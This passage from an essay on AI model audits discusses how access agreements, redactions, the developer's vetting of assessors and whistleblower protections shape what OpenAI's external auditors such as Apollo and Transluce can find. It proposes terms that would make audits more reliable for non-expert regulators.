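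The three researchers warned that their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are following it. It would help to have a written list of what employees may tell an assessor, a rule that a truthful answer to an approved assessor's question is never a breach, and a review by someone outside management before the company dismisses a person who has recently dealt with an auditor. These terms would also help OpenAI, which could then show that an employee had gone beyond the list.

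### How protective terms interact with skill

An access agreement that admits only vetted experts may protect the developer well and give the public a skilled reviewer, but the principal then depends on a redacted summary. Suppose that, in the bank example, the expert writes that a model "failed under weak elicitation", and the company removes the last three words because its testing methods are a trade secret. The regulator then knows no more than the lay reader did and approves the model. If the company removed such details from every report, the regulator would gain nothing from having an expert.

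A company might remove the words only when the elicitation was weak. A regulator who could see the gaps would soon learn to treat them as a warning, but under terms like those of the monitoring test, the regulator might not know that anything had been removed. Under Apollo's terms, the expert could write that the missing words concerned the quality of the test and that the conclusion was weaker without them. That would give a lay regulator enough reason to withhold approval, without revealing any method.

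The developer can also influence which experts do the work. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams. It has good reason to reject someone with ties to a competitor or a poor record of keeping secrets. But suppose one qualified candidate in five knows how to find a particular kind of flaw. If Apollo chooses a team of six, its actual size, without regard to that skill, the team has a 74 per cent chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.8⁶). If the developer rejects those candidates, the chance is zero, but a lay principal would not notice because the remaining team will still have impressive credentials. The agreement could allow rejections only for security or conflicts of interest and require the auditor to publish how many there were.

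If an access agreement lists what the auditor can have, technical expertise matters before the auditor sees any evidence, because the auditor has to know what to ask for. An engineer would ask for checkpoints from before the model's safety training, which an accountant may not know exist. If the agreement instead lets the auditor see everything an employee in a given role can see, the company has to name any exceptions, and an auditor without technical expertise can ask a specialist which of them matter.

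Technical specialists can leave gaps too. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests in its first six weeks, but will learn how the results affect release decisions only if a planned second project goes ahead in early 2027. A governance auditor would probably have asked about release decisions first, since a thorough test protects nobody if the people who approve releases ignore it. Under the first set of agreements, nobody has to compare the test results with the approval records.

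People who rely on an audit but lack technical expertise can still ask for a list of every access request the company refused, every redaction it made and every assessor it rejected. The list would give the company's reason for each decision and the auditor's view of whether it could have changed the audit's conclusion. It would not reveal the company's secrets, and a second expert could use it to judge whether the auditor had been too accommodating.
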